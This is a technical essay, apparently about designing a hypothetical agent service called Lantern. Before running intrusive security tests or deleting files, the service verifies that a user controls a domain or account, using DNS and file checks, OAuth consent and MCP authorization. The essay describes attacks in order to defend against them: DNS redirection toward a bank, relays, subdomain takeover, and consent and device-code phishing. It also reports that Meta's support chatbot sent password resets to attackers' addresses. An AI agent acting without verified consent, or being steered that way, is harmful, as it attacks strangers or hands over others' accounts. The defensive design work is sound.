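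Lantern can also be stricter than the certificate authorities by requiring every vantage point to agree. Authorities tolerate some disagreement because legitimate checks sometimes fail at one vantage point. In *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let's Encrypt*, Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues put such failures at around 1%, mostly because of DNS delays and configuration errors, and a retry usually fixed them. A service that runs a few hundred checks a day can handle that many failures. Some shops will fail every time because they block foreign visitors or give different DNS answers in different regions. Lantern should tell them which location disagreed and what the check found there.

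A route hijack requires control of a network or one of its border routers, and other operators can see the false announcement. An attacker who wants to misuse a security test against a small shop will more likely trick the shop's administrator. A validating resolver is enough for repairing broken links. The extra vantage points are worth using before an intrusive test because they take little effort compared with the damage a wrong result could do.

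If the target is a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange, where a hijack might earn back its cost, Lantern can repeat the whole check the next day. Birge-Lee and colleagues proposed a similar delay for certificates in 2018. If the route to a domain had only just appeared, the certificate authority would wait, so that an attacker would have to keep the hijack going for hours and network operators would have time to notice it.

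## What a passed check covers and how long it stays valid

A user who passes a check for shop.example will often want the agent to work on www.shop.example and the server behind it too, and to work on both again next week. What the check covers and how old it is determine how much of this work it justifies.

### Subdomains

When a certificate authority finds its token in the DNS records of shop.example, the CA/Browser Forum allows it to issue certificates for shop.example and every name under it, such as stock.shop.example. If the authority finds the token in a file on a website instead, the check covers only the exact host name that served the file.

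The difference follows from how the DNS works. Whoever manages the records of shop.example can create any name beneath it, or point an existing one to their own server, so they could pass a separate check for each name anyway. Someone who can only add files to the shop's web server can't do that, and the machine behind stock.shop.example may belong to another department.

A passed check covers a domain and its subdomains, but not its parent domains. To check www.stock.shop.example, an authority can remove labels from the left and look for the token at stock.shop.example or shop.example. But a token at stock.shop.example is not evidence of control over shop.example, because the owner of shop.example may have given that subdomain to someone else.

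All this assumes that anyone who can publish the token can also change the domain's other records, which isn't always true. If the shop lets an employee add records only under Lantern's label, that employee will pass the check without controlling any of the subdomains. The problem is worse if a hosting platform lets customers choose any name under platform.example and publish TXT records there, because a customer who chose _lantern-challenge could pass Lantern's check for the entire platform. Platforms can prevent this by refusing names that begin with an underscore.

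### Public suffixes and hosting platforms

Registering a name under co.uk doesn't give the registrant control of the other names under it. The CA/Browser Forum therefore tells certificate authorities to refuse a certificate for *.co.uk, which would cover every name directly below co.uk, unless the applicant proves rightful control of all of them. The DNS doesn't mark where the registry's part of a name ends, so certificate authorities normally consult the Public Suffix List.

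The list has one section for registries' suffixes, such as co.uk, and a private section for companies that give out names under their own domains. The forum recommends that authorities consult only the registry section when they decide whether to issue these certificates. This suits hosting platforms, which may need one certificate for all their customers' sites.

Lantern should use both sections. The operator of platform.example can redirect every customer's site, so it will pass a DNS check, but berg.platform.example belongs to a separate business with its own customers and data. A pass for the platform shouldn't let the agent attack that business's site. Lantern also can't assume that an unlisted domain has only one user, since platforms don't have to join the list. It's safer to have the user name each site to test than to let the agent search for everything that ends in platform.example.

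### The companies and machines behind a name

Suppose help.shop.example is an alias for a page run by a company that handles customer support for hundreds of shops. A certificate for that name does little harm to the support company, so the certificate rule is reasonable. But the shop can't give permission for an intrusive test, even though it controls the name, because the test would hit the support company's servers, where other shops' messages are stored.

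An attacker could exploit this. Anyone who controls a domain can point it to any address on the internet without asking whoever uses that address. An attacker could register a domain, publish Lantern's token there and point the domain to a bank's server. The DNS check would correctly pass, because the attacker does control the domain. If the agent then tested the server, it would be attacking the bank.

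A file check at the same address would fail, because the attacker can't put a file on the bank's server. This is a stronger reason to require both checks than the risk of an old DNS login. Certificate authorities also have separate methods for checking control of an address, and since March 2026 they can no longer use control of an address to prove control of the name that points to it.

Passing both checks doesn't rule out a relay. The attacker could run a server that returns Lantern's file but forwards all other requests to the bank. Lantern might notice the bank's name on the login page, but it can't reliably detect a relay from outside.

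Even when the user is honest, a passed check covers only what the user controls. Anna Berg may rent a virtual server from a cloud provider and fully control its software, but the provider still runs the physical machine, the network and the control panel, and may host other customers on the same hardware. The check covers a test of her login page, but the agent would need the provider's permission to flood the server with traffic or try to break out of the virtual machine, because both affect the provider and its other customers.

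### What can change after the check

In the following example, every check gives a correct result, but the agent attacks a stranger:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | Lantern finds its token in the DNS records of shop.example. The subdomain stock.shop.example points to 203.0.113.20, a rented server. |
| Tuesday 16:00 | The shop retires its stock system and cancels the server. Nobody deletes the DNS record. |
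| Wednesday 09:00 | The hosting company rents the same address to a dental clinic. |
| Thursday 02:00 | The agent looks up stock.shop.example, gets 203.0.113.20 and starts its test. |

Repeating the DNS check on Thursday wouldn't help, because the shop still controls the name. A file check at stock.shop.example would fail, which would protect the clinic.

Certificate authorities worry about the opposite danger, that whoever receives the old address can place a file there and obtain a certificate for stock.shop.example. Fiebig and Borgolte (2019), in *Extended Security Considerations for the Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ESecACME)*, call this a "use-after-free" attack and note that an authority can hardly detect it without the domain owner's help. They recommend a DNS check protected by DNSSEC, or proof that the applicant holds the private key of an earlier certificate. Holding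 an old key is weaker evidence than it seems, because honest administrators lose old keys and a previous owner of the domain may still have one.

An agent service needs both the DNS check, in case the server's new tenant poses as the shop, and the file check, in case the shop's old name leads to the new tenant.

A domain's owner can also change. If the shop forgets to renew shop.example, a stranger may eventually register it. If Lantern keeps results for 90 days, Anna's account could still show the domain as verified after the stranger has opened a different business there. Fiebig and Borgolte suggest that authorities may treat ownership as unsettled for 72 hours after a domain transfer and ask for more proof. Lantern could likewise postpone intrusive tests for a few days.

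A dishonest user can make the change deliberately. They pass both checks with their own server, wait for Lantern to finish, and then point the name to the bank. If the record has a TTL of a few seconds, the agent's next lookup returns the bank's address.

Lantern can miss any of these changes if it reads an old answer from a cache. Some resolvers return expired records when a domain's DNS servers don't respond. Fiebig and Borgolte warn that this can continue for up to a week, and that an attacker can prolong it by flooding those servers with traffic. They tell authorities to turn this feature off and to issue nothing while the domain's servers are unreachable.

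### Abandoned DNS entries

The forgotten record for stock.shop.example is an abandoned DNS entry. In a subdomain takeover, an attacker gains control of whatever such an entry points to. The attacker may not need to be assigned a particular IP address by chance. If sale.shop.example is still an alias for a closed hosting account, they may be able to claim the subdomain from a new account, as at Kuocai and Yundun.

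The attacker can then pass a file check for sale.shop.example but not for shop.example, so the rule that a file covers only one host limits the damage. An abandoned delegation is more serious. A delegation is a record that assigns a whole subdomain to another set of DNS servers, so an attacker who takes over those servers can pass DNS checks for the subdomain and everything below it.

It is harder to say how common takeovers are. The study APNIC described counted vulnerable hosting services, so a builder can't use it to estimate how many of a typical company's subdomains are exposed. If the agent finds an abandoned entry, it should report it to the user, because the entry is a security problem the shop will want to fix. The agent should leave the machine behind the entry alone.

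### How long certificate authorities can rely on a check

An authority doesn't have to repeat the check for every certificate. The CA/Browser Forum limits how old the result can be when the authority issues a certificate, and also how long the certificate can last. Adding the two gives the longest time for which one check can have an effect:

| Certificates issued from | Maximum age of the check | Maximum life of the certificate | Total |
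|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 10 days | 47 days | 57 days |

Before March 2026, a certificate authority could rely on a domain-control check for up to 398 days before issuing a TLS certificate, and the certificate could then last another 398 days. A certificate could therefore still be valid more than two years after anyone had checked who controlled the domain.

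The forum sets a much shorter time limit for Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) records, which come closer to permission. A domain's administrator can publish these records to list the authorities that may issue certificates for the domain. After reading them, an authority must issue the certificate within eight hours, or within the record's TTL if that is longer. An agent about to run an intrusive test should follow the eight-hour rule rather than the 200-day one, and even eight hours is a long time if the user might be dishonest.

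Authorities can also revoke, or cancel, a certificate. They must do so within 24 hours if the holder asks, if the holder reports that the original request was unauthorized, or if evidence emerges that the control check was unreliable. They have up to five days in some other cases, such as when a court has taken away the registrant's right to use the name. Certificates that last seven days or less are exempt.

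Revocation is less useful to an agent because it can't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as deleting a database. Lantern can cancel future work and stop a running test, but a 24-hour deadline for doing so would be too long. If the shop's administrator removes the record or objects through the contact page, the agent should stop at its next step.

### Standing records

With a ten-day limit, renewing a check each time it expires would take about 37 checks a year for each domain. A standing record avoids most of the work because the administrator publishes it once, and the authority looks it up again whenever it needs a new result.

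ACME's version is dns-persist-01, which Heurich and colleagues specify in a draft from March 2026. A record for the shop might look like this:

```
_validation-persist.shop.example. 3600 IN TXT
    "authority.example; accounturi=https://authority.example/acct/123;
     policy=wildcard; persistUntil=1798761600"
```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| authority.example | The certificate authority that may use the record |
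| accounturi=… | The address of the ACME account that may request certificates |
| policy=wildcard | Extends coverage to all subdomains (optional) |
| persistUntil=… | The end date in seconds since the start of 1970, which works out as 1 January 2027 (optional) |

The record contains no random token. The authority only confirms that it names both the authority and the account making the request.

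The CA/Browser Forum lets an authority reuse the result of such a lookup for at most ten days. The draft reduces this to the record's TTL if that is shorter, so with the example's TTL of 3,600 seconds, the authority would have to repeat the lookup after an hour. The end date prevents new lookups from passing but doesn't cancel a result that the authority already has. Without policy=wildcard, the draft also limits the record to shop.example itself, whereas the forum's rules would allow an authority to include the subdomains.

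#### The case for them

Frank's *DNS-PERSIST-01*, written for Let's Encrypt, makes a practical argument for a standing DNS record. Software that answers one-off DNS challenges usually needs a password for the DNS, and companies often copy that password to many machines. With a standing record, only the administrator needs it. But the ACME account's private key then becomes the main thing to protect, because anyone who steals it can get certificates without changing the DNS for as long as the record remains.

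In March 2026, a reviewer of Sahib and colleagues' draft argued on the IETF's mailing list that control at a single moment is a poor basis for most actions that follow a check, because those actions have lasting effects. The reviewer added that random tokens leave administrators with records that nobody understands. The reviewer thought best practice was a persistent record that clearly authorizes a named party to do a particular thing, but still supported publishing the draft because it improves on what many services do now.

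This argument is stronger for certificates than for agents. A certificate lasts for months, while an intrusive test may take an hour, and control during that hour is much of what Lantern needs to know. But the reviewer is right that a random token is a poor way to express permission. An administrator would find it much easier to understand, question and delete a record that lists which account may run intrusive tests and until what date.

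#### The objections

*What's taking DNS-PERSIST-01 so long?* (Gardner, 2026) describes an earlier proposal for standing records. Amazon had used a CNAME version since 2017 and proposed adding it to the forum's rules in November 2024. The certificate authorities voted in favour, Apple voted against, and Google and Mozilla abstained. Apple's Clint Wilson objected that a certificate would come to represent "the authorization of a business relationship" instead of the authorization of a key. He linked much of the risk to long certificate lifetimes and reuse periods.

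In April 2025 the forum agreed to shorten both, and in October it unanimously approved the persistent TXT record. This order supports Wilson's point that a standing record is more acceptable when authorities have to reread it often.

Helme, a security researcher, welcomes the method for sites that struggle with the existing ones, but he is still uneasy about a permanent record. He plans to have software update the record every week and set its end date two weeks ahead. This brings back the regular DNS changes the method was meant to avoid, but a forgotten record would expire within two weeks.

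The most serious technical objection is that the account address comes from the ACME server. An attacker could persuade a user's software to connect to a dishonest server, which supplies the address of the attacker's own account at the real authority. Once the user publishes that address, the attacker can obtain certificates for the domain. This attack fails against dns-01 because the user's software computes part of the value from its own key. Gable (2026) argued on the IETF's list that the standing record should also contain something the user's software has computed, and supported adding the account's key. The drawback is that a record containing the key would need an update each time the user replaced their key, while the account address stays the same.

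The problem has delayed the method, which Let's Encrypt had aimed to offer to the public in the second quarter of 2026. According to *Dns-persist-01 deployment status and timeline*, a thread on its community forum, the method works on the test servers, but Let's Encrypt won't deploy it publicly until the IETF group has settled this issue. Gardner, whose company sells certificate-management software, expects that to take until about mid-2027.

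Lantern would have the same weakness if its users copied an account number from a chat window into a standing record. An attacker who substituted their own number could request tests until somebody noticed, whereas substituting their own one-off token would gain them only one test.

#### What an agent service could use

Lantern could combine a standing record for permission with a fresh token for control. The standing record might look like this:

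```
_intrusive-test._lantern-permit.shop.example. 300 IN TXT
    "account=7c1e09; names=shop.example,www.shop.example; until=2026-12-31"
```

The record lists the exact names it covers, so an administrator doesn't have to know the rules on subdomains. But it can't show that the person who wrote it was entitled to give permission, and someone who buys the domain may inherit the record without understanding it. Lantern would still ask the user to publish a fresh token before the first intrusive test for these reasons.

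Lantern should reject a standing record that contains anything it doesn't recognise, as with its one-off tokens. Heurich and colleagues require authorities to ignore unknown attributes, but if the shop's administrator added "hours=night" and Lantern ignored it, Lantern would test the shop in the middle of the day.

### Rechecking and fixing the target

The risk of an accidental change grows with the age of the check. Suppose that 2% of websites move to another server or change hands each year. If Lantern relies on a check from 100 days ago, the chance that the site has changed since then is about 0.5%, or 1 in 180. For a check from ten minutes ago, the chance is about 1 in 2.6 million. The older check is 14,400 times as risky whatever the true rate is.

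A dishonest user doesn't change the site at random, and can wait until just after the recheck. The agent therefore also needs to keep the verified name and address fixed while it works. Neither measure is enough alone:

| Change after the first check | Recheck only | Fixed address only |
|---|---|---|
| The hosting company gives the address to a clinic | The file is missing, so the agent stops | The agent attacks the clinic |
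| The user points the name to a bank just after the last check | The agent attacks the bank | The agent stays on the user's server |
| A stranger registers the expired domain | The DNS record is missing, so the agent stops | The agent tests the old server, whoever now uses it |

For an intrusive test or a deletion, the procedure could go like this:

1. Lantern records the names, the address of each one and the actions that the user has requested. It asks the user to leave the DNS record and the file in place until the job ends.
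2. Just before the first step that the agent can't undo, Lantern looks up the DNS record again without using a cache, and requests the file from the recorded address.
3. If both are still there, the agent connects only to that address and ignores any later change in the DNS. It doesn't follow redirects to other names.
4. Lantern repeats the check before each further irreversible step, and every few minutes during a long test. If the check fails, the agent stops and reports what changed.

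Finding the same token again shows that nobody has removed it, but not that the user could publish a new one today. For a job that lasts weeks, Lantern should occasionally issue a new token. An account reached through OAuth needs a separate check, because the credential can expire or the account holder can withdraw it.

Content delivery networks complicate this procedure because they may serve shop.example from many addresses and change them often. If the recorded address stops working, the agent should pause while Lantern checks the new one. The agent must also send the name shop.example with every request, or it may attack another site that shares the address.

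## Asking the account holder through OAuth consent

Suppose Anna Berg asks Lantern's agent to delete the duplicate files from her cloud drive, which she signs in to as anna.berg@drive.example. A DNS check can't show that she controls the account, just as it can't for a mailbox or a code repository, but the storage company knows who can sign in to each account and can ask that person directly.

An agent that skips this step can give an attacker access to someone else's account. Attackers seized thousands of high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support chatbot to send a new password to their own email address, according to reports summarised by Art (2026) in *Autonomous offensive security agents, impactful application flaws, and fwd:cloudsec videos*. The chatbot didn't check whether the address belonged to the account, a fault Meta has fixed. Meta could have compared the address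 with its own records, but an outside agent doesn't have those records and needs the provider to confirm who controls the account.

OAuth is the usual way to ask an account holder for consent. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the IETF's current advice on using it safely. A draft, *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2025), would extend that advice to threats discovered since.

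### The authorization code flow

OAuth has several procedures, or flows. The authorization code flow suits most agents. Before any user arrives, Lantern registers with the storage company, receives a client ID and tells the company which address to send users back to. Anna's request then goes like this:

1. Lantern generates a random secret, the code verifier, and stores it with Anna's browser session. It also computes the verifier's SHA-256 hash, the code challenge.
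2. Lantern redirects Anna's browser to the company's sign-in page. The address includes the client ID, the return address, the scopes that Lantern wants and the code challenge.
3. Anna signs in on the company's own page.
4. The company shows a consent screen with Lantern's name and the permissions it wants, and Anna approves.
5. The company redirects her browser to Lantern's return address and adds a short-lived authorization code.
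6. Lantern's server sends the code and the verifier straight to the company, which hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge from step 2.
7. If they match, the company issues an access token. The agent includes it in every request, and the company refuses anything outside the approved scopes.

The request in step 2 looks like this, with line breaks added and some values shortened:

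```
https://login.drive.example/authorize
    ?response_type=code
    &client_id=lantern
    &redirect_uri=https://lantern.example/callback
    &scope=openid email files.read files.trash
    &state=kq81Vt0c…
    &nonce=n7Rw2x…
    &code_challenge=E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
    &code_challenge_method=S256
```

The verifier and challenge together make up Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE). The verifier behind this challenge is `dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk`. Anyone who reads the request sees only the hash and can't recover the verifier from it.

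### What each step prevents

An older flow let the application collect the user's password instead of sending the user to the company's page as in step 3. Lodderstedt and colleagues now forbid it because it gives attackers more places to steal passwords from and trains users to type them into pages other than the company's own. The flow also wasn't designed for two-factor sign-in.

The return address matters because whoever receives the authorization code may be able to use it. Some companies used to accept any address that matched a pattern. Lodderstedt and colleagues give the example of https://\*.somesite.example/\*, which is meant to allow any subdomain. Poorly written software might let the first asterisk stand for any characters and accept https://attacker.example/.somesite.example, which is on the attacker's domain. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore require the company to compare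 the whole address with the registered one, character by character. The only exception is the port number when an application runs on the user's own computer.

PKCE protects against a stolen code. If an attacker finds Anna's code in a log before Lantern has used it, they can open their own session at Lantern, claim Anna's drive and submit her code as if the company had just sent it to them. Without PKCE, Lantern would exchange the code for an access token to Anna's drive and credit the drive to the attacker. PKCE has Lantern send the verifier from the attacker's session with the code, and the company refuses the exchange because that verifier doesn't match the challenge from Anna's session. ACME's account key stops a similar substitution in a DNS check.

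The company must also reject a code after its first use. If the same code arrives twice, somebody has probably stolen it, and the company should cancel the access tokens it issued for that code.

Agents often connect to many providers, and one of them may be dishonest. In a mix-up attack, the dishonest provider tricks Lantern into sending it a code that came from an honest one. To prevent this, before step 2 Lantern records which provider it expects a response from. In step 5 the provider includes its identifier in a field named iss, and Lantern stops if that identifier doesn't match the recorded provider.

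### What an access token shows

An access token from this flow shows that someone who was signed in to this account gave this application specific permissions. The company will also enforce the limits of those permissions. But the token doesn't show that the person who agreed is the one in the chat, that they can make decisions for an employer, or that they agreed to delete any particular file.

The first gap allows a version of the relay attack on DNS checks. An attacker tells Lantern that anna.berg@drive.example is their drive, receives the link from step 2 and sends it to Anna, claiming it is for a free storage upgrade. She signs in at the real company and approves a genuine request from Lantern. If Lantern uses only the state value to find the request's session, it will connect Anna's drive to the attacker's chat. PKCE doesn't help, because Lantern will supply the verifier from the attacker's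 session.

Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore require the application to tie each request to the browser that started it. Lantern can set a cookie in that browser before step 2 and reject any reply that arrives without it. Anna's browser doesn't have the attacker's cookie, so the attack fails. Builders of chat agents could easily leave this check out, because honest users often read the link on one device and open it on another. For those users, Lantern can replace the cookie check by asking whoever returns from the company to sign in to Lantern, and continuing only if that account started the chat.

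Even then, Lantern can't tell Anna from someone using her unlocked laptop. An agent that operates Anna's browser could also click "Allow" without her consent, so it should stop at the consent screen and let her decide.

If the drive belongs to Anna's employer, her approval doesn't show that the employer wants the files deleted. The same problem can arise on a personal drive, where a folder may hold files that other people shared with Anna and still need.

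When Anna approved files.trash, she was probably thinking of a few hundred duplicate photographs. But the scope covers every file she can remove, and the company can't tell whether the agent has mistaken two versions of a contract for duplicates. To confirm that she approves a particular deletion, the company has to ask her separately at the time.

### Matching the account to the claim

Anna may have a personal account and a work account at the same company, and her browser may be signed in to the wrong one. Lantern needs to know which account approved the request before it deletes anything. Many providers support OpenID Connect, an addition to OAuth that supplies this information. Because Lantern requested the openid and email scopes, it receives a signed ID token alongside the access token in step 7, with contents like these:

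```
{
  "iss": "https://login.drive.example",
  "sub": "84620175",
  "aud": "lantern",
  "auth_time": 1797069600,
  "exp": 1797073200,
  "nonce": "n7Rw2x…",
  "email": "anna.berg@drive.example",
  "email_verified": true
}
```

| Field | What Lantern checks |
|---|---|
| iss | The issuer is the storage company that Lantern recorded before step 2 |
| aud | The company issued the ID token to Lantern, not to another application |
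| nonce | The value is the one Lantern sent in this request |
| auth_time | The user signed in recently (here, at 10:00 UTC on 12 December 2026) |
| exp | The ID token hasn't expired |
| email | The address is the one that Anna named in her claim |
| sub | On later visits, the account number is the same as before |

Lantern should use the email address only to connect Anna's claim to an account the first time, and only when the issuer is the company that runs drive.example. After that, it should identify the account by iss and sub together. A provider can give an old address to a new customer, and some let an administrator enter an address that the user doesn't control. A sub value stays with one account, but a different provider might use the same value for someone else.

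If the address doesn't match, the agent should stop and tell Anna which account she signed in to. It shouldn't tidy that account's drive, even though it now has an access token for it.

An access token that the user pastes into the chat isn't good evidence. It may have come from any application the account holder once approved, including one the attacker runs. Lantern should accept only access tokens that it received in step 7.

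For a repository, Lantern also has to check the account's role in it, because someone can sign in as anna-berg and have only read access to an organisation's code. Lantern can look up the role with a read-only query, using the access token it now has.

### Consent phishing

In consent phishing, attackers register their own application with a real provider and persuade the victim to approve it. The FBI alert *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (1 September 2026) describes attacks since late 2025 on prominent people, their families and their acquaintances. The attackers posed as government officials or journalists on a messaging app and sent a link to a supposedly shared file, which led to the provider's genuine permission screen. Clicking "Allow" let the attackers' application read and send email from the victims' accounts.

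A strong password and two-factor sign-in don't prevent this, because the victim really does sign in. Changing the password afterwards doesn't help either. The victim has to remove the application in the account's security settings.

The attackers can't use the resulting access token to pass Lantern's check, because the provider issued it to a different application. But if they can read the victim's email, they may be able to reset the password of the account they want Lantern to act on, then sign in and approve Lantern's request themselves.

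Attackers used the same idea against companies that keep customer records in Salesforce. They phoned employees and pretended to be IT staff, Cybersecurity Dive reported in June 2025. During the call, they guided the employee to Salesforce's page for connecting applications and had them approve an altered version of Data Loader, a Salesforce program for exporting data in bulk. Google said the program sometimes appeared under a different name or branding. The attackers then copied the company's data and demanded money. Google, which calls the group UNC6040, concluded that the attackers relied on manipulating people and found no case in which they had exploited a flaw in Salesforce itself.

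In a September 2025 advisory on the campaign, the FBI said the attackers also asked some victims for passwords and two-factor codes, which they used to add the application themselves.

### Device-code phishing

Televisions and command-line programs often can't show a sign-in page, so OAuth has a device flow for them. The device displays a short code, and the user enters it on the provider's website from a phone or laptop. When the user approves, the provider issues an access token to the device.

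Nothing connects the browser to the device, so Lantern's cookie has no equivalent here. An attacker can start the flow on their own machine and send the code to Anna, perhaps calling it a "meeting code". If she enters it on the provider's genuine page and approves, the attacker's machine gets access to her account.

The codes normally expire after 15 minutes, which used to limit attackers who sent them by email. Help Net Security's *AI-enabled device code phishing campaign exploits OAuth flow for account takeover* describes how attackers' software got around this limit by generating codes dynamically. An advisory from Singapore's IMDA warns that once the account holder approves, attackers keep their access for as long as the credentials for renewing it remain valid, which can be long after the attack.

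Device-code phishing attacks grew quickly in 2026. The security company Push Security saw a 15-fold increase in attacks on Microsoft 365 users since the start of the year, according to Okta's *Device code phishing*. On 7 April, ThaiCERT's *Alert* (2026) put the rise at 37-fold and counted at least 11 ready-made phishing kits, including one called EvilTokens. These increases may have started from a small base, though. Microsoft's review of the first quarter said device-code phishing had not yet reached the scale of the other email threats it described. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million business email compromise attacks in the same quarter.

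Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) ranks EvilTokens among the top phishing services and reports that Microsoft and its partners had disrupted the service's infrastructure by September.

The device flow provides poor evidence for an ownership claim, because the person who starts it and the person who approves it can easily be strangers. ThaiCERT advises organisations to switch it off if they don't need it. A builder may want to use it for an agent that runs on a remote server without a browser, since it was designed for roughly that situation, and it may be acceptable when the user alone bears the risk of a mistake. For ownership claims, Lantern can instead run the authorization code flow on its own website and pass the result to the agent.

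### Administrator approval

A company can also require an administrator to approve an application before employees connect it to their work accounts. An attacker then has to deceive one of a few administrators, who see such requests regularly, instead of any employee.

Administrator approval also gives some evidence of the employer's permission. If Anna's company has approved Lantern for its drives, somebody responsible for those accounts has agreed to let employees use it there. That doesn't establish whether Anna may delete the sales team's folder, because the administrator approved the application without reviewing any particular job.

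OAuth consent isn't a complete defence against phishing. The FBI notes that Salesforce applications need approval from an administrator or a "sufficiently privileged user", and the attackers persuaded people with that authority to give approval. Lantern can make the administrator's decision easier by requesting few permissions and explaining what each one is for.

### Asking for less

Many OAuth scopes grant far more access than the task needs. In 2026, a researcher found that an attacker could steal the OAuth token of someone using github.dev, GitHub's browser-based code editor, by getting them to open a specially made link. Art reports that the editor had opened only one repository, but the token also gave access to the user's other repositories, including private ones. If the token had been limited to the open repository, the flaw would have exposed only that repository.

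Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend limiting each access token to the minimum the task requires, and to one service or a few. The provider must then check on every request that the token covers that service and that action. Lantern could request only files.read at first, show Anna the duplicates, and request files.trash when she wants to move them to the trash. If the provider has separate scopes for moving files to the trash and for deleting them permanently, Lantern should request the trash scope, because Anna can undo that action.

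A scope is only a name, so files.trash can't express "in the Photos folder". RFC 9396, an OAuth extension from 2023, lets the application send a structured description instead:

```
"authorization_details": [{
    "type": "file_cleanup",
    "locations": ["https://api.drive.example"],
    "actions": ["list", "trash"],
    "identifier": "folder-8842"
}]
```

The company could then show Anna a consent screen that names the Photos folder, and refuse any request from the agent to access another folder. The extension requires providers to reject types and fields they don't recognise, so they can't silently ignore a restriction. One of its examples is consent to a single bank payment that specifies the amount and the recipient.

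The drawback is that the company has to define "file_cleanup" and build the consent screen for it, so an agent can't use the extension with a provider that offers only ordinary scopes. In that case, Lantern has to enforce the folder limit in its own software, and Anna has to trust that it does.

### Expiry and withdrawal

Access tokens often expire after about an hour, so a stolen one soon stops working. For longer jobs, the provider may issue a refresh token, which Lantern can exchange for a new access token without involving the user. Applications that can't store a secret securely, such as programs on a user's computer, usually receive a new refresh token each time they use one. If the old refresh token is used again, either the application or a thief is using a copy, and the provider can cancel the whole chain of tokens.

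Most access tokens work for anyone who has them. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend tying each token to a cryptographic key that the application holds, so a thief would also need the key.

A successful refresh shows only that the provider hasn't ended the application's access, not that Anna is present or still remembers agreeing. Repeating the whole flow may show little more, because a provider that recognises the browser and the application can skip the sign-in page and consent screen and return a code within a second.

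Before a large deletion, Lantern should ask the provider for a new sign-in and a new consent screen, both of which OpenID Connect allows. It should then check auth_time to confirm that the sign-in took place. When the job ends, Lantern should revoke its refresh token instead of keeping it in case Anna returns. If she removes Lantern in her account settings, an access token already in use may keep working until it expires, depending on how the provider checks it. Lantern should still stop as soon as it learns that she has removed it.

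### OAuth in the Model Context Protocol

Agents now often reach drives, mailboxes and repositories through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to tools. A program called an MCP server offers tools such as "list files" and "move to trash", and the agent's application connects to it as a client. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), dated 28 July, contains the current rules for access.

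If Lantern's agent contacts an MCP server for the drive without an access token, the server replies with status 401 and should name the scope the agent needs, such as files:read. The server also gives the agent the address of the authorization server, which signs users in and issues access tokens. Anna's browser then goes through the authorization code flow as before.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to use PKCE, check that the authorization server supports it, and refuse to continue if it doesn't. The client must also name the MCP server for which it wants the access token, and that server must reject tokens meant for any other service. This prevents a malicious calendar server from using the token it receives to access Anna's drive.

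The July revision made several of these checks stricter. For example, clients must now check the issuer's identifier whenever it is present, which blocks mix-up attacks. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six such changes and notes that all of them apply ideas OAuth users have known for years.

Permissions can still build up. If the agent later tries to delete a file, the server replies with status 403 and names the missing scope. The client should then request a new access token that covers this scope and all the earlier ones. That saves Anna from repeated consent screens, but after a month of varied tasks, one token may cover everything the agent has ever needed. The first request can also be too broad, because if the server doesn't name a scope, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the specification, that list should be minimal,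 but the server's operator decides what to include.

An MCP connection isn't evidence of consent by itself, because the protocol makes authorization optional. Servers that run on the user's computer normally take their credentials from the machine's settings. The agent might therefore access a drive with a key that a colleague of Anna's saved on the computer last year, without anyone signing in or agreeing to the task.

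An attacker can also bypass consent when an MCP server passes requests on to another company's service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a server that uses one client ID at the storage company for every application that connects through it. Anna approves the server once, and the company sets a cookie to record her consent. An attacker then registers an application with the server and sends Anna a link. When she opens it, the company detects the cookie and skips the consent screen, so the attacker gets access she never approved. To prevent this, the server must keep its own list of the applications each user has approved. It must also show a consent page with the application's name, the scopes and the return address before it sends the user to the company.

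### When the employer gives consent

Many companies dislike having every employee approve every tool separately. An MCP extension that became stable in June 2026 moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the service employees use to sign in to their work software. An administrator chooses which groups may use which MCP servers. When Anna signs in, her agent exchanges a signed statement from the identity provider for an access token, and she never sees a consent screen for each server.

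Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) names Okta as the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code support it as clients, and seven companies, including Asana, Figma and Atlassian, support it in their servers. Adoption is still early, and Atlassian described its version as a private beta in July.

An access token obtained this way shows that the employer lets this employee use this application with this service. That is better evidence of the employer's permission than Anna's click, and it keeps her from connecting a personal account by mistake. But she may not know that the agent has access, so the token is no longer evidence that she agreed to anything. Lantern should record which of the two procedures it used, because someone reviewing a deletion later would otherwise assume that Anna had approved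 the access.

### Credentials for agents

When Lantern's agent moves a file to the trash, the storage company sees Anna's account and Lantern's client ID. It can't necessarily tell that an AI agent made the request, which agent it was, or what Anna had told it to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, January 2025) proposes adding this information to OAuth and OpenID Connect. The user would issue the agent a signed delegation credential that identifies them both and lists the agent's permissions and limits. A service could then verify that the request comes from an AI agent acting for a particular person, and that this person has allowed the action.

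South and colleagues argue that a limit in the agent's instructions is one-sided. Anna can tell the agent to leave her contracts alone, but the storage company doesn't know this and will let the agent delete them. In their example, a text-only agent logs in to a medical portal as a doctor. The portal gives it a patient's full records, including a specialist's video that the agent can't process, and the agent produces a diagnosis without it. If the credential had described the agent's limits, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

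They also propose turning a user's ordinary-language instructions into rules that software can enforce and auditors can inspect. This would help with the folder problem, but a faulty translation would produce a precise rule that Anna never intended, so she would need to see the finished rule before signing it.

Since then, services have mostly adopted ordinary OAuth. South and colleagues wrote that MCP, as it stood in January 2025, offered only optional access controls instead of broader identity management. MCP has since added the OAuth flow and the employer's version of it, but neither includes their full credential.

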